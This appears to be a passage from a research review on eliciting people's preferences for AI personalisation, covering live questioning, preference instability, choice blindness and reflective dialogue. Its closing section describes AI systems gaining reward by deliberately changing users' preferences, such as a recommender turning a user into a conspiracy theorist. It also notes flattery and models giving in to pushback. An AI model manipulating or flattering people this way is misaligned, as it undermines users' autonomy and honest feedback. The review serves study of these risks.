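Someone may pick one film over another for its humour, its cast or its length, and the choice alone does not show which mattered. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) let people correct the system's guesses about what their choices implied. A language model first identified ten dimensions on which films differ, such as emotional depth and the amount of action. After each choice, two groups saw three statements about what it implied. One group could keep or remove each statement, and the other could change it on a five-step scale from preferring to skip something to loving it. A third group saw no statements.

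The researchers ran the experiment with 449 people choosing films and 450 judging moral dilemmas, in groups of about 150. Each person made 20 choices. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how accurately the model predicted a person's choice when that choice was left out of its training.

| Change to the model | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Use ten named dimensions in place of ten random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
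| Then let people keep or remove statements | +4.5 | −0.7 (not significant) |
| Or let people adjust statements on a scale | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The largest gains came from limiting the model to a few sensible dimensions, which required no extra answers from the participants. For films, though, a standard statistical method for finding dimensions did equally well. A gain of 4.5 points means roughly one more correct prediction in 20.

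The benefit of corrections faded as the model saw more choices. Corrections also took extra effort, since judging three statements after each of 20 choices adds 60 judgements. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not test whether people would have done better to spend that effort on more choices. In a new field, a developer would also need a small pilot study to decide how much weight to give the corrections.

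With films, people who could keep or remove statements about their tastes preferred the resulting profile and rated the model's prediction more highly, but its measured accuracy did not improve. Developers should therefore check predictions against users' later choices and not rely on users' approval of the profile.

### What one more question gains

The 28 volunteers gave 15 answers each and chose the adapted replies 17 points more often than an even split, a gain of about one point per answer. Some of that lead may not have depended on their own answers. In PRISM-X, using about 46 stored ratings per person gained roughly three points over pooled training, or less than a tenth of a point per rating. For moral dilemmas, 60 judgements about the system's statements added 4.5 points of accuracy, or less than a tenth of a point per judgement. These studies measured different things, so the figures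 show only how widely estimates vary.

Early answers are also more valuable than later ones, which an average doesn't show. In the simulated PRISM test, going from five answers to ten added only 3.5 points. The pattern was similar when real people corrected the system's statements. A developer with little access to users may therefore gain more by asking many people a few questions each than by asking a few people many questions, if a good model of the population already exists.

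None of these studies gave one group of people live, adaptive questions and another group the same number of similar questions fixed in advance. Such an experiment would need many participants. If the interval reported by Shenfeld and colleagues reflects variation between volunteers, individual win rates had a standard deviation of about 25 points. With that much variation and 15 test comparisons per person, the experiment would need about 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point advantage, and about 1,100 in each group for a three-point advantage.

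## Whether being asked changes the answers people give

A system that questions people live can learn from each answer, but each question may also influence what the person says next. How much this matters depends on whether people report preferences they already have or work them out when asked.

### Held, discovered or constructed

Economists usually assume that people have preferences that their choices reveal. To explain inconsistent choices, they add random noise to a fixed preference, as the Bradley-Terry model does. Two answers to the same question can then differ, but the noise averages out over many answers, and the order of the questions has no lasting effect.

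The economist Charles Plott argued in 1996 that people discover their tastes through experience. *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) summarises his view as holding that people do not know their true tastes until they have tried the options, and even then learn them incompletely. If so, people's answers should become more reliable and more stable with practice.

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic argue that people often construct a preference as they answer. If so, the wording, order and available options can shape the preference itself, and practice may not remove their influence.

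An experiment could distinguish these views. Half of a group would first answer 50 questions about which reply is more useful, and the other half would answer 50 about which is more pleasant. Both halves would then make 200 ordinary comparisons. If people already held their preferences, the halves should agree from the start of the ordinary comparisons. If people are discovering their tastes, the halves' answers should grow more alike over time. A difference that never shrinks would suggest that people construct their preferences as they answer.

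Each view may be right about some preferences. Someone can want accurate answers for years, much as most PRISM-X participants still endorsed what they had written two years earlier. The same person can form an opinion about bullet points only when they see two layouts side by side.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts a classic experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position, and people instead described differences that did not exist. Because the pairs were identical, the experiment is weak evidence about strong preferences, but it does show that something irrelevant can settle a tie without people noticing. This is why careful researchers randomise which response appears on the left. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec are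 well known for showing that arbitrary numbers can shift the prices people will pay, but Alós-Ferrer and Granic cite two later papers that cast doubt on such findings.

### Does choosing something make people like it more?

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced an experiment in which people rate several items, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually goes up and the rejected item's rating goes down. The standard explanation, cognitive dissonance, is that giving up an item with attractive features is uncomfortable, and that people reduce the discomfort by changing how much they like each item. If the effect is real, every comparison a person makes could change the preferences that the next one is meant to measure.

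In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen objected that the same pattern can appear when nobody's liking changes. Suppose a person's true liking for each of two paintings is equally likely to be 5 or 7, and each rating is randomly one point too high or too low. If both paintings are first rated 6, either could truly be a 5 or a 7. Half the time the true values differ, and the person picks the 7. The other half of the time they are equal. Averaged over all cases, the true value is 6.5 for the chosen painting and 5.5 for the rejected one. The second ratings will therefore differ by one point on average, because the choice reflects differences in liking that the first ratings did not show.

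Researchers can remove this artefact by adding a comparison group that rates everything twice before choosing. Sorting that group's ratings by its later choices produces the same one-point gap, so only a larger gap in the main group is evidence that choosing changes liking.

The objection led to a long dispute. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, complained that researchers were still publishing studies with the old design. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that Chen and Risen's general proof was wrong, though part of the result can be recovered. They also noted that the gap appears in experiments with blind choices, which reveal nothing about what people like.

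The best summary of the corrected experiments is a meta-analysis by Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*. It pooled 43 studies designed to avoid the artefact, with 2,191 participants in total, and found an effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49). Publication bias did not appear to explain the result. The original design therefore exaggerated the effect, but choosing does seem to change people's preferences somewhat.

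*Do Choices Affect Preferences?*, however, reports no evidence that choosing changed preferences in an experiment where people compared items directly. Alós-Ferrer and Granic ran a large preregistered experiment with lotteries that paid real money. People first chose between a target lottery and one that was clearly better or clearly worse. The researchers picked this alternative at random, and so controlled whether people took or rejected the target. When people later chose between the target and a third lottery, they picked the target almost equally often whether they had taken or rejected it before.

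That first choice was obvious, so it involved no painful trade-off and little dissonance. Comparing two chatbot replies often involves a trade-off, such as thoroughness against clarity, which makes it more like the choices in Brehm's design. But Brehm's design measures how much people like the same items they chose or rejected, and a developer rarely asks about the same reply twice. For preference learning, it matters more whether choosing one concise reply makes a person like concise replies more in general, and the meta-analysis does not settle that.

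### Choices that people never made

In choice-blindness experiments, the researcher secretly swaps a person's choice for a different one and asks them to explain it. When Petter Johansson and colleagues did this with photographs of faces in 2005, people noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Many gave detailed reasons for preferring a face they had rejected. When researchers reversed people's moral opinions in the same way, people noticed between a third and a half of the reversals.

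Wu tested this on comparisons of AI responses. Fifty people each judged 20 pairs from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless replies. After some choices, a new page showed the response they had selected and asked them to justify their choice. Four times per person, the page showed the rejected response instead. People failed to report 182 of the 200 swaps, or 91%. One participant had chosen an answer that explained why Lucifer is associated with the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

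The 91% figure overstates how easily preferences change. Language models sorted the written justifications by content, with some human checking:

| What the justification referred to | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The response the person had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The swapped response | 42 | 21% |
| Nothing specific | 71 | 35.5% |
| The swap itself | 18 | 9% |

Only about a fifth of the justifications clearly adopted the swapped response. Nine people reported no swaps during the task but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards, so some had noticed without objecting. The page also showed only one response, which made checking difficult. Many of the original choices were probably weakly held, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels just 56% of the time.

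The swaps also came after people had chosen, so they did not affect the labels an ordinary project would have collected. The experiment is therefore not evidence that 91%, or any other share, of labels are wrong. It is more relevant to systems that tell people what they seem to prefer. Wojtowicz and colleagues, for example, asked people to confirm or remove statements about what their choices implied. Choice blindness suggests that some people will approve a mistaken statement. They may even come to agree with it. Wu cites experiments in which swapped face preferences carried over into later choices and reversed political opinions shifted voting intentions.

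Simulated respondents are a poor guide to how people react to a system that describes their preferences. Wu told fifteen language models, in a neutral tone, that they had chosen the response they had rejected. Nine of them accepted this in at most 1.5% of cases, probably because their earlier answer was still in the conversation. When the user instead disagreed with the model's choice and urged it to reconsider, the median model gave in 91% of the time.

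### Feedback on a learner that improves

People who train a system may judge its behaviour against what it did before. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing some green squares. After each step, the workers gave feedback on a slider from −50 (severe punishment) to 50 (generous praise).

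The dog could not learn. Depending on the group, in its first two attempts it followed a bad route through the green squares, an acceptable route that avoided them but took a detour, or the best route. In the third attempt it took the acceptable route in every group. The table shows how people rated the first step of this attempt.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
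| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Acceptable | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step if the dog had been doing badly and to punish it otherwise. The difference between the last two groups was not statistically significant. The experimenters had also told each group in advance how good its dog was, so the ratings may partly reflect that description.

MacGlashan and colleagues regard feedback that depends on the learner's current behavior as a sensible way to teach. They propose interpreting it as the value of an action minus the average value of what the learner currently does. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3. A learner that nearly always takes the worst action should get about +1 for trying the middle one. Once it nearly always takes the best action, it should get about −1 for the middle one. A learning method that treats both ratings as measurements of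 a fixed score will average them to about 0, although each rating was informative when the person gave it.

Old ratings can mislead a developer who reuses them offline. Users may have given a mediocre reply a thumbs-up because the chatbot was usually worse then, and the same reply might annoy them today. It helps to record which version of the model each rater had been using.

Pairwise comparisons offer some protection because only the gap between the two scores matters, and rising expectations may lower both equally. Ziegler and colleagues' 1-to-10 ratings drifted as labellers got used to the policy, which may be one reason they used choices among responses in their final experiments. But comparisons do not help when people start to care about different things. For example, a person may begin to choose by tone once every reply is accurate.

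### Criteria that change during grading

*Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes how this can happen within a single session. Nine professionals who had built applications with language models used a tool that helps write automatic checks for a model's output. The model had to pick out well-known people, places and organisations from 100 tweets. Participants chose criteria and graded outputs with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, while the tool looked for checks that agreed with their grades.

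Five of the nine participants changed their criteria as they graded. They wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of mistake, and they reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants first rejected any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to accept those that were mostly proper nouns. Another was unsure whether "Nike" should count if the tweet had only mentioned "#Nike", and said "it's hard to know until you see it".

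Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but had to start grading to find out what those were. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they did not think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Consistent labels therefore do not always reflect stable preferences.

The sample was small, and all the participants had responded to a post about this problem. No comparison group read the outputs without grading them, so reading alone may have been enough to change the criteria. The 100 outputs already existed, so the study does show that criteria can shift without any change in the model. People who label a fixed dataset may also change their standards as they go, in which case its labels will reflect different criteria.

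*Who Validates the Validators?* suggests asking people to reconsider earlier grades after they revise a criterion. A developer with a budget of 20 answers could show the person ten examples before starting to count answers. According to the paper, criteria probably never settle completely, since new outputs can always raise new questions.

### The same question on different days

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) measured how much answers vary by asking people which of two patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. Each participant could take part in ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 questions per session. Six questions came up in every session, with the patients and features reordered so that the questions were harder to recognise. The researchers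 analysed answers from 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second.

Stability is the share of a person's answers that match that person's most common answer. In the second study, it averaged above 99% for the three easy questions and between 86% and 88% for the three controversial ones. Only five of the 52 people answered each of the six questions the same way every time. If someone picks the same patient 86% of the time, any two of their answers will match about 76% of the time. The measure also slightly overstates consistency, because someone who answers 20 repetitions by tossing a coin will have an average stability of about 59% rather than 50%.

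People answered less consistently when a Bradley-Terry model fitted to their own choices gave the two patients similar overall scores. They also took longer when they departed from their usual answer. The model of fixed preferences with random noise predicts this pattern for near-ties. Preferences constructed on the spot would probably also vary most when neither option is clearly better, so the finding does not rule them out.

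Boerstler and colleagues also looked for changes in how people decide. They trained a separate statistical model on each session and compared the models' predictions across all possible pairs of patients. In the second study, models from two sessions with the same person agreed 80% of the time. Models of an artificial respondent that always followed the same rule agreed 89% of the time. The researchers take the difference as evidence that people change their decision rules between sessions. But the artificial respondent never made a random error, so random errors by the human participants could also explain the difference.

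Models of different people agreed 73% of the time, about six percentage points less than models of the same person on different days. This comparison is uneven and can make people look more inconsistent than they are. The models used to compare people each learned from all of a person's sessions, while those used to compare days each learned from one session and were therefore less accurate.

Unstable answers are a particular problem for active selection, which often asks about close calls. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated people whose preferences changed early in the questioning and then settled. When the options had few features, one active method, which tracks its uncertainty, recovered quickly and still did better than random questions. When the changes were drastic and the options had many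 features, both active methods tested matched random questions or did worse, because they relied on answers that no longer applied.

The benefit of active selection also depended on the source of the noise. The same method kept its advantage when the only noise was that answers were less reliable for close pairs, but when the preferences themselves varied from one answer to the next, active selection helped only if the variation was small.

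Wu's experiments with reward models suggest that mistakes on close pairs do more harm than mistakes on clear ones. Wu reversed 30% of the labels in the Anthropic dataset and counted how often the resulting reward model disagreed with one trained on the original labels. The two models disagreed on 23% of test pairs when the reversed labels came from the clearest pairs, and on 40% when they came from the closest. This test is harsher than real indecision, because a wavering person gives the unusual answer only some of the time, while Wu reversed every label in the chosen group and so taught the model the opposite preference.

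### Instructions and interfaces

How a question is asked can change the answer even when the person's goals stay the same. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people a delivery game with fixed rules. A player loses one point for each move, gains one for each coin, and gains 50 for reaching the destination. People then compared short sections of two routes.

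A person can reasonably judge such a section by the points scored in it or by the quality of the decisions. Suppose both vehicles make three moves. The first collects two coins but ends three steps further from the destination than it started, while the second collects nothing but ends three steps closer. The first is 2 points ahead so far, but the second will finish 4 points ahead if both now drive straight to the destination. The researchers tried to push people towards one way of judging or the other.

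| What the researchers changed | People per group | Shift towards points so far | Shift towards good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the relevant figure for each route | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught it in one game, then asked about another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Yes, small | Not significant |

The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The reworded questions asked which path had better immediate outcomes or reflected better decision-making. In another version of the game, with an element of chance, neither rewording significantly shifted answers in the intended direction, but one significantly shifted them in an unintended direction. The groups were small, and the tests compared individual answers rather than people, so they probably overstate how certain the results are.

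The rules fixed what people should want, so their answers shifted because they understood the question differently, not because their goals changed. A developer who sees answers change after an interface update should consider this explanation before concluding that preferences have changed. The effect can also be useful, since in most of the experiments a learning method recovered the game's scoring better when the researchers had steered people towards the way of judging that the method assumed.

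Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite work by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their answers because they believed they were training a system. Some overrode their own judgement to teach the system a norm they approved of. This can also happen with a fixed dataset if the labellers know what their answers are for.

### How to isolate the effect of a responsive system

Live labelling can affect people in three ways. Answering questions may change what they like or which criteria they use. The order of the questions may also matter, including whether the responses they judge improve over time. Finally, people may react to seeing the system change because of their answers, and this is the only one of the three effects that requires live labelling.

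Researchers can isolate this effect by giving a control group someone else's questions. One person answers questions live, and the system adapts to that person. A partner then sees the same prompts and responses in the same order, but the partner's answers change nothing. Both take the same test before and after the questions. Two more groups can measure the other effects. The table shows invented results for people whose systems moved towards shorter replies, and for their partners.

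| Group | Between the two tests | Chose the shorter reply, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | No questions | 60% | 62% |
| Shuffled | The live group's questions in random order | 60% | 68% |
| Matched sequence | The live group's questions in the original order | 60% | 72% |
| Live | Questions that adapt to the person's own answers | 60% | 80% |

In this example, taking the test twice adds two points, answering the questions adds six, the order of the questions adds four, and seeing the system respond adds eight. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 25 points, researchers would need about 150 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the eight-point effect.

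The comparison is fair only if everyone believes the same thing about whether the system is learning from them. Partners should also have similar tastes at the start. Otherwise the questions, which are designed for the live group, will suit that group better than their partners.

Chen and Risen's objection applies here too. Suppose the first test underestimates how much someone likes short replies. During the live questions that person will often choose short replies, the system will move towards them, and the second test will probably give a higher figure even if the person's taste never changed. The partner's errors on the first test are unrelated to the direction in which the system moves. Part of the eight points could therefore be an artefact. Researchers could estimate its size by having another group take both tests before the live questions begin.

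None of these studies compares a live group with a matched one. MacGlashan and colleagues came closest, since every participant trained a dog whose behaviour was scripted in advance. The full comparison would also need a group whose dogs learned from the feedback, and a matched group whose dogs were scripted to repeat what those dogs did. Their experiment shows that a learner's history affects feedback, but not whether people respond differently when they cause the improvement themselves.

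Even when answers are collected in advance, the act of answering and the order of the questions can affect them. Someone who labels 100 pairs makes 99 choices before the last one, and their criteria may shift along the way. Any shift affects the finished dataset, which usually does not record the order. A developer can limit the damage by giving each labeller the questions in a different random order, which spreads order effects across the dataset, and by saving each order to check for drift later.

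Live learning makes this harder because the order of questions depends on the answers. Suppose choosing a short reply makes a person slightly more likely to choose the next short one. In a shuffled dataset, this adds roughly equal error to many different comparisons. In a live session, the system may respond to the first choice by writing shorter replies, and the person's growing preference for them will seem to confirm that this was right. Reserving a few questions for subjects that seem settled helps with this too, especially if those questions use responses from the original model. But with only ten or twenty answers per person, even three such questions use up a noticeable share.

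## Whether live questioning makes judgement more considered

Someone who changes an answer during live questioning may have thought harder about it, or the questions may have influenced them. Suppose a person prefers short medical explanations at first and long ones after ten questions. They may have noticed that the short ones left out side effects, or they may have got used to long replies after seeing several good ones. The recorded answers look the same in both cases, so a developer needs other evidence to decide which answers to trust.

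### Telling reflection from influence

The simplest check is for a developer to ask the same question again a few days later, without showing the earlier answer, and see whether the person still holds the new view.

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, describe a shift that faded even sooner. They asked 200 US adults to give advice on three real dilemmas and to report their value priorities after each. For the second dilemma, some participants talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while others read fixed considerations generated by the same models. The researchers told the chatbots to support people's thinking without recommending an action or promoting any value. Compared with the readers, all three chat groups moved towards personal priorities and away from social ones, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. By the third dilemma, which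 nobody discussed with a chatbot, the difference had almost disappeared. This suggests the effect was temporary, although the third dilemma was new and the researchers did not test whether people still stood by their earlier advice.

A lasting change in judgement may still result from pressure. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which a chatbot instructed to shift people's moral judgements did so for two weeks after five-minute chats. Asking people again after a delay can therefore reveal weak pressure but not strong pressure.

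A developer can also test whether the order of the questions affects people's final views by randomly assigning them to see the same material in different orders. If 70% of each group finally prefers long explanations, the order made little difference. If the figures are 80% and 55%, many people's final view depended on what they saw first. This test compares groups, so it cannot show which individuals the order influenced. It also misses any slant that every order shares. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, three chatbots from different companies all moved people in nearly the same direction, so switching chatbots might not have revealed the influence either.

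The developer can also ask for a reason that the system did not supply. To identify one, the developer needs a record of what the person thought beforehand. In *Reflecti-Mate* (2026), a study of a chatbot for personal decisions, participants wrote down their thoughts without help before they talked to the chatbot. Comparing such notes with later explanations would show which reasons appeared only after the chatbot had raised them.

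A reason learned from someone else, such as a teacher or friend, can still be a good one. But people can also invent reasons, as the choice-blindness experiments showed. A stricter version of the test applies the reason to a new case. If someone now prefers long explanations because they mention side effects, the developer can offer a short reply that mentions side effects and a long one that does not. If that is the person's real reason, they should choose the short reply.

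### A dialogue designed to make people reflect

Blair, Larson and Law (2025) built reflection into the questioning in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*. In their first study, 21 people taught a system what they meant by "respectful" behaviour in a simple game where a character gathers apples and rubbish on land divided among four owners. In the second, nine people taught it how a self-driving car should act when every option might harm someone.

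The dialogue had several steps:

1. The system sorted possible behaviours into clusters and showed a typical example from each. The person judged every example and explained why.
2. A language model, GPT-3.5, guessed which features the person was using and suggested others they might consider.
3. The person explained why each of these features did or did not matter. If their view had changed, they could go back and revise their earlier feedback once.
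4. The system found the example whose label it was least sure of and asked the person to judge and explain it.

The whole conversation then became part of the prompt for a language model, which judged new cases on the person's behalf. After the dialogue, participants labelled 50 cases, which the researchers used to test the methods. They compared this method with a similar one that chose examples in the same way and collected explanations, but left out the reflective dialogue. They also compared it with small neural networks trained on up to 30 of each person's 50 labels.

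| | Respectful behaviour | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Accuracy without the dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Accuracy of a network trained on 30 of the person's labels | 59% | 79% |
| Average length of the dialogue | 16 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Approximate time to label 30 cases | 8 minutes | 7 minutes |

The first column uses balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to respectful and disrespectful cases. The dialogue improved accuracy by 9 points in the first study (95% confidence interval 5 to 13) and by 12 in the second (4 to 27). The second result is much less certain because it comes from only nine people.

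The dialogue used only four examples per person in the first study and six in the second, so it looks very efficient when the budget is counted in examples, but less so when it is counted in minutes. At their usual labelling speed, participants could have labelled about 59 cases in the time the first dialogue took and about 78 in the time the second took. For the self-driving car, 30 labels took less than half as long as the dialogue and gave better predictions. For respectful behaviour, the dialogue did better, probably because people's definitions varied and were hard to learn from labels alone. A network trained on everyone's labels for that task did no better than chance.

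These results measure prediction accuracy and do not show that people judged better. Participants labelled the test cases after the dialogue, so any change in their views also changed the labels that counted as correct. Suppose someone first defines respect as staying on one's own land, then agrees when the system suggests that picking up rubbish might matter too. They label the test cases accordingly, and a model given the conversation predicts those labels well. Its accuracy would rise by the same amount whether the suggestion had improved the person's judgement or merely planted an idea.

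In interviews after the first study, five participants said the system's suggestions had led them to reconsider or revise their definitions. Blair and colleagues regard this as a benefit of reflection. But they also report that the method helped when people's opinions stayed fixed, which suggests that part of the gain came from people explaining their existing views more fully.

A follow-up study could separate these effects by having people label the same cases before the dialogue, immediately afterwards and a week later. Half the participants could answer the system's questions without seeing its suggestions. If their views changed as much as the other participants' and the changes lasted, that would be better evidence of reflection than higher accuracy would be.

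### How people describe forming a view

*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 members of the US public about who should receive a kidney when only one is available. The interviewers asked which facts about patients should matter, then presented three pairs of patients and asked participants to choose one from each pair and explain why.

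Four of the 20 participants changed their minds about whether a fact mattered while they were giving reasons. Two reconsidered whether a patient's dependents should count. Another had dismissed the hours a patient could work after the transplant, but considered them in a later comparison, "even though I said that shouldn't matter", having come to see them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. The interviewers had put working hours on the list of facts, but the participant seems to have made the link to quality of life independently. The change is therefore more likely to have come from reflection than if the participant had agreed with a suggestion, though nobody checked whether the participant still held this view days later.

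Six of the 20 participants were unsure about some of their judgements, and several wanted more information about the patients. A system that recorded only their choices would miss this uncertainty. Someone might also fill in the missing facts differently each time, for example by imagining a patient's child as a toddler once and a teenager the next time. Their answer could then change even if their values had not.

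People also simplified hard decisions. Some ignored small differences, or counted dependents only as "some" or "none". Others picked the patient who did better on one important fact, or gave each patient points. Many said that assigning weights to the facts came closest to what they were doing, but they could say only which facts mattered more, not by how much. Keswani and colleagues conclude that people partly construct their moral preferences as they go, and that discussion may be worth including in the questioning if the answers then better represent people's final views.

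In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version of the study by Boerstler and colleagues, with 404 people who each completed three to five sessions. On average, participants changed their answers to a repeated kidney question between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the question. Statistical models fitted to each of a person's sessions agreed less when the sessions were further apart in time. Random error alone would reduce agreement by the same amount however long the gap, so at least some people seem to have changed how they decided.

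Each repeated question appeared twice in every session, and that makes a rough calculation possible. Suppose a person's two answers differ 12% of the time within a session and 20% of the time between sessions. If preferences stay fixed within a session and errors are equally common in all sessions, the share of preferences that reversed between sessions is

(0.20 − 0.12) / (1 − 2 × 0.12)

or about 11%. The calculation would not show whether those reversals were improvements. For some participants, Keswani and colleagues traced the change to using fewer facts in later sessions. These people may have worked out what mattered most, or they may have grown tired of weighing eight facts about each patient. Slow answers are no guarantee of careful thought either: people who took longer over the repeated questions were less consistent, even after the researchers adjusted for difficulty.

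Participants also drop out during the wait. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, only 404 completed at least three sessions. Those who stayed may have been more interested or more careful than those who left, which would make opinions look more stable than they are in the wider population.

### What changing preferences do to a learner

A change of mind is a problem for any system that learns from earlier answers, even if the new view is wiser. The 2024 simulations by Keswani and colleagues show how quickly active selection recovers from such a change. Each simulated person scored options on between 3 and 15 features and answered up to 50 questions. The researchers averaged results over 50 simulated people and tested predictions on 1,000 new comparisons per person.

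One active method selected the question that was the closest call. The other, a Bayesian method, selected the question with the highest information gain. Both were compared with selecting questions at random.

The simulated people changed their preferences once, after 10, 20 or 30 questions, in one of these ways:

- They simplified, and used only one feature from then on. In one version it was the feature that had mattered most to them, and in another a random one.
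- They started with one feature and later took all of them into account.
- They switched to an entirely new set of weights.

Before the change, both active methods predicted better than random questioning. With five features, when people simplified to their most important feature after ten questions, the Bayesian method regained its lead over random questioning within about ten more. After a complete switch, regaining the lead took up to 20 questions.

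With ten features, recovery was much slower. When people simplified after 20 or 30 questions, both active methods did no better than random questioning, and sometimes worse, for the rest of the session. The same was true after a complete switch. Random questioning also learns from outdated answers, but it does not use them to choose the next question. An active method does, so it may keep asking about details of a preference that the person no longer has.

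In another set of simulations, the learner's model treated each feature as independently adding to or subtracting from an option's score, but the simulated people used if-then rules, let the importance of one feature depend on another, or considered features unavailable to the learner. Active selection kept some advantage when the mismatch was small but lost it when the mismatch was large, because the questions that seemed most informative under the wrong model were not especially informative about the person. In the kidney interviews, people used thresholds and let the importance of one fact depend on others, which suggests that such mismatches are common.

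In the last set, which added noise, the Bayesian method kept its advantage when only the choices between close options were unreliable, but not when the person's weights varied a lot from one question to the next. The method that asked about close calls was less robust to unreliable choices and kept its advantage only when there was little noise.

All of these results come from simulated people, most of whom have very simple preferences. Keswani and colleagues note that a proper test would require putting both actively chosen and random questions to real people.

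### Remedies on a budget of twenty answers

Repeating a few questions can show whether instability is a problem, with little loss of information. If people make errors 20% of the time, a new answer provides at most 0.28 bits. When a question's two answers were equally likely beforehand, asking it a second time adds about 0.18 bits, because the second answer helps to correct an error in the first. Replacing three new questions with three repeats therefore loses about 0.29 bits, roughly what one new answer provides. This assumes that people do not simply repeat an answer they remember, and distinctive text is harder to disguise than the kidney questions were.

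A developer learns little about any one person by repeating three questions. With a 20% error rate, someone whose preferences never changed would still contradict themselves on at least two of the three about 24% of the time, compared with 76% for someone who had reversed all three preferences. Repeats are more useful when a developer has many users. If 100 people each answer three repeated questions, the overall rate of agreement is accurate to within about five percentage points.

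Another remedy is to give early answers less weight. Keswani and colleagues suggest ignoring some of them, or weighting each answer by the inverse of its age. If preferences have not changed, however, the learner discounts good evidence. The effective sample size, a standard measure of how much evidence remains, is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. The table applies this measure to 20 answers.

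| Weighting | Equivalent number of full answers | Share of weight on the first ten |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 20 | 50% |
| Ignore the first five | 15 | 33% |
| Halve the weight for every ten answers of age | 17 | 33% |
| Inverse of age | 8 | 19% |

If a person changed their mind halfway through, gradually discounting older answers reduces the influence of their old preferences as much as ignoring the first five answers does, and it loses less information. Weighting answers by the inverse of their age reduces that influence further but leaves the equivalent of only eight answers, which is too great a loss unless the developer has good reason to expect a large change. Discounting also gives more weight to the person's latest answers, so if the questions influenced their preferences, it amplifies that influence.

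Random questions, which occasionally return to subjects that seem settled, also have a disadvantage, because they may be less informative than well-chosen ones. If a well-chosen question is worth two random ones, making four of the 20 questions random loses the equivalent of two well-chosen answers. If selection has no advantage for this person, nothing is lost. Four random questions are too few to measure accurately whether the learner's predictions have become worse, but they may be about a preference that has changed.

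Using all three remedies together would take up roughly six of the 20 answers, which is too many for a problem that may not exist. With many users, a developer could begin with repeats and add the other remedies only if people contradict themselves more often across sessions than within them. With a single user, it may be better to use repeats only for the preferences that will affect the most replies.

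### When a learner gains by changing people

Any influence on the person discussed so far has been a side effect of asking questions. A system could also be rewarded for changing what people want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this risk in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, using a model in which a person's preferences are part of the situation that the system can affect.

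In one of their examples, a recommendation system can show Bob a conspiracy theory or do nothing at each step. Bob rates the first theory −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one +100. If doing nothing scores 0, showing him conspiracy theories gives a total of −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. A system trained to maximise his total rating over three or more steps therefore does best by changing him, although he would have objected at the start.

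Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a simple case in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and a change from one to the other cannot be undone. If the system can earn a higher average score after changing the person than it could before, and it plans far enough ahead, every optimal strategy changes the person, because the changed person is easier to satisfy.

A similar argument, not found in the cited work, applies to prediction. A system rewarded for predicting people's answers correctly could gain by encouraging them to have simple preferences, since someone who always picks the shorter reply is easier to predict than someone who weighs length, tone and accuracy.

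The argument holds only if the system can change people's preferences, its training rewards what happens after the change, and it discovers during training that changing them increases its reward. Ordinary active selection does not meet all three conditions, because a rule that picks the next question for its information gain optimizes only one step ahead and gets no reward when the person is satisfied or predictable. The risk is greater if a developer uses reinforcement learning to train the questioner over whole conversations, with the user's final rating as the reward.

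Looking only one step ahead is still an incomplete defence, because a misleading headline can win a click immediately and a flattering reply can win a single comparison. Carroll and colleagues point out that planning further ahead can sometimes reduce such tactics, because people eventually stop trusting a source that misleads them. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update illustrates how immediate approval can reward the wrong behaviour even without a long-term plan.

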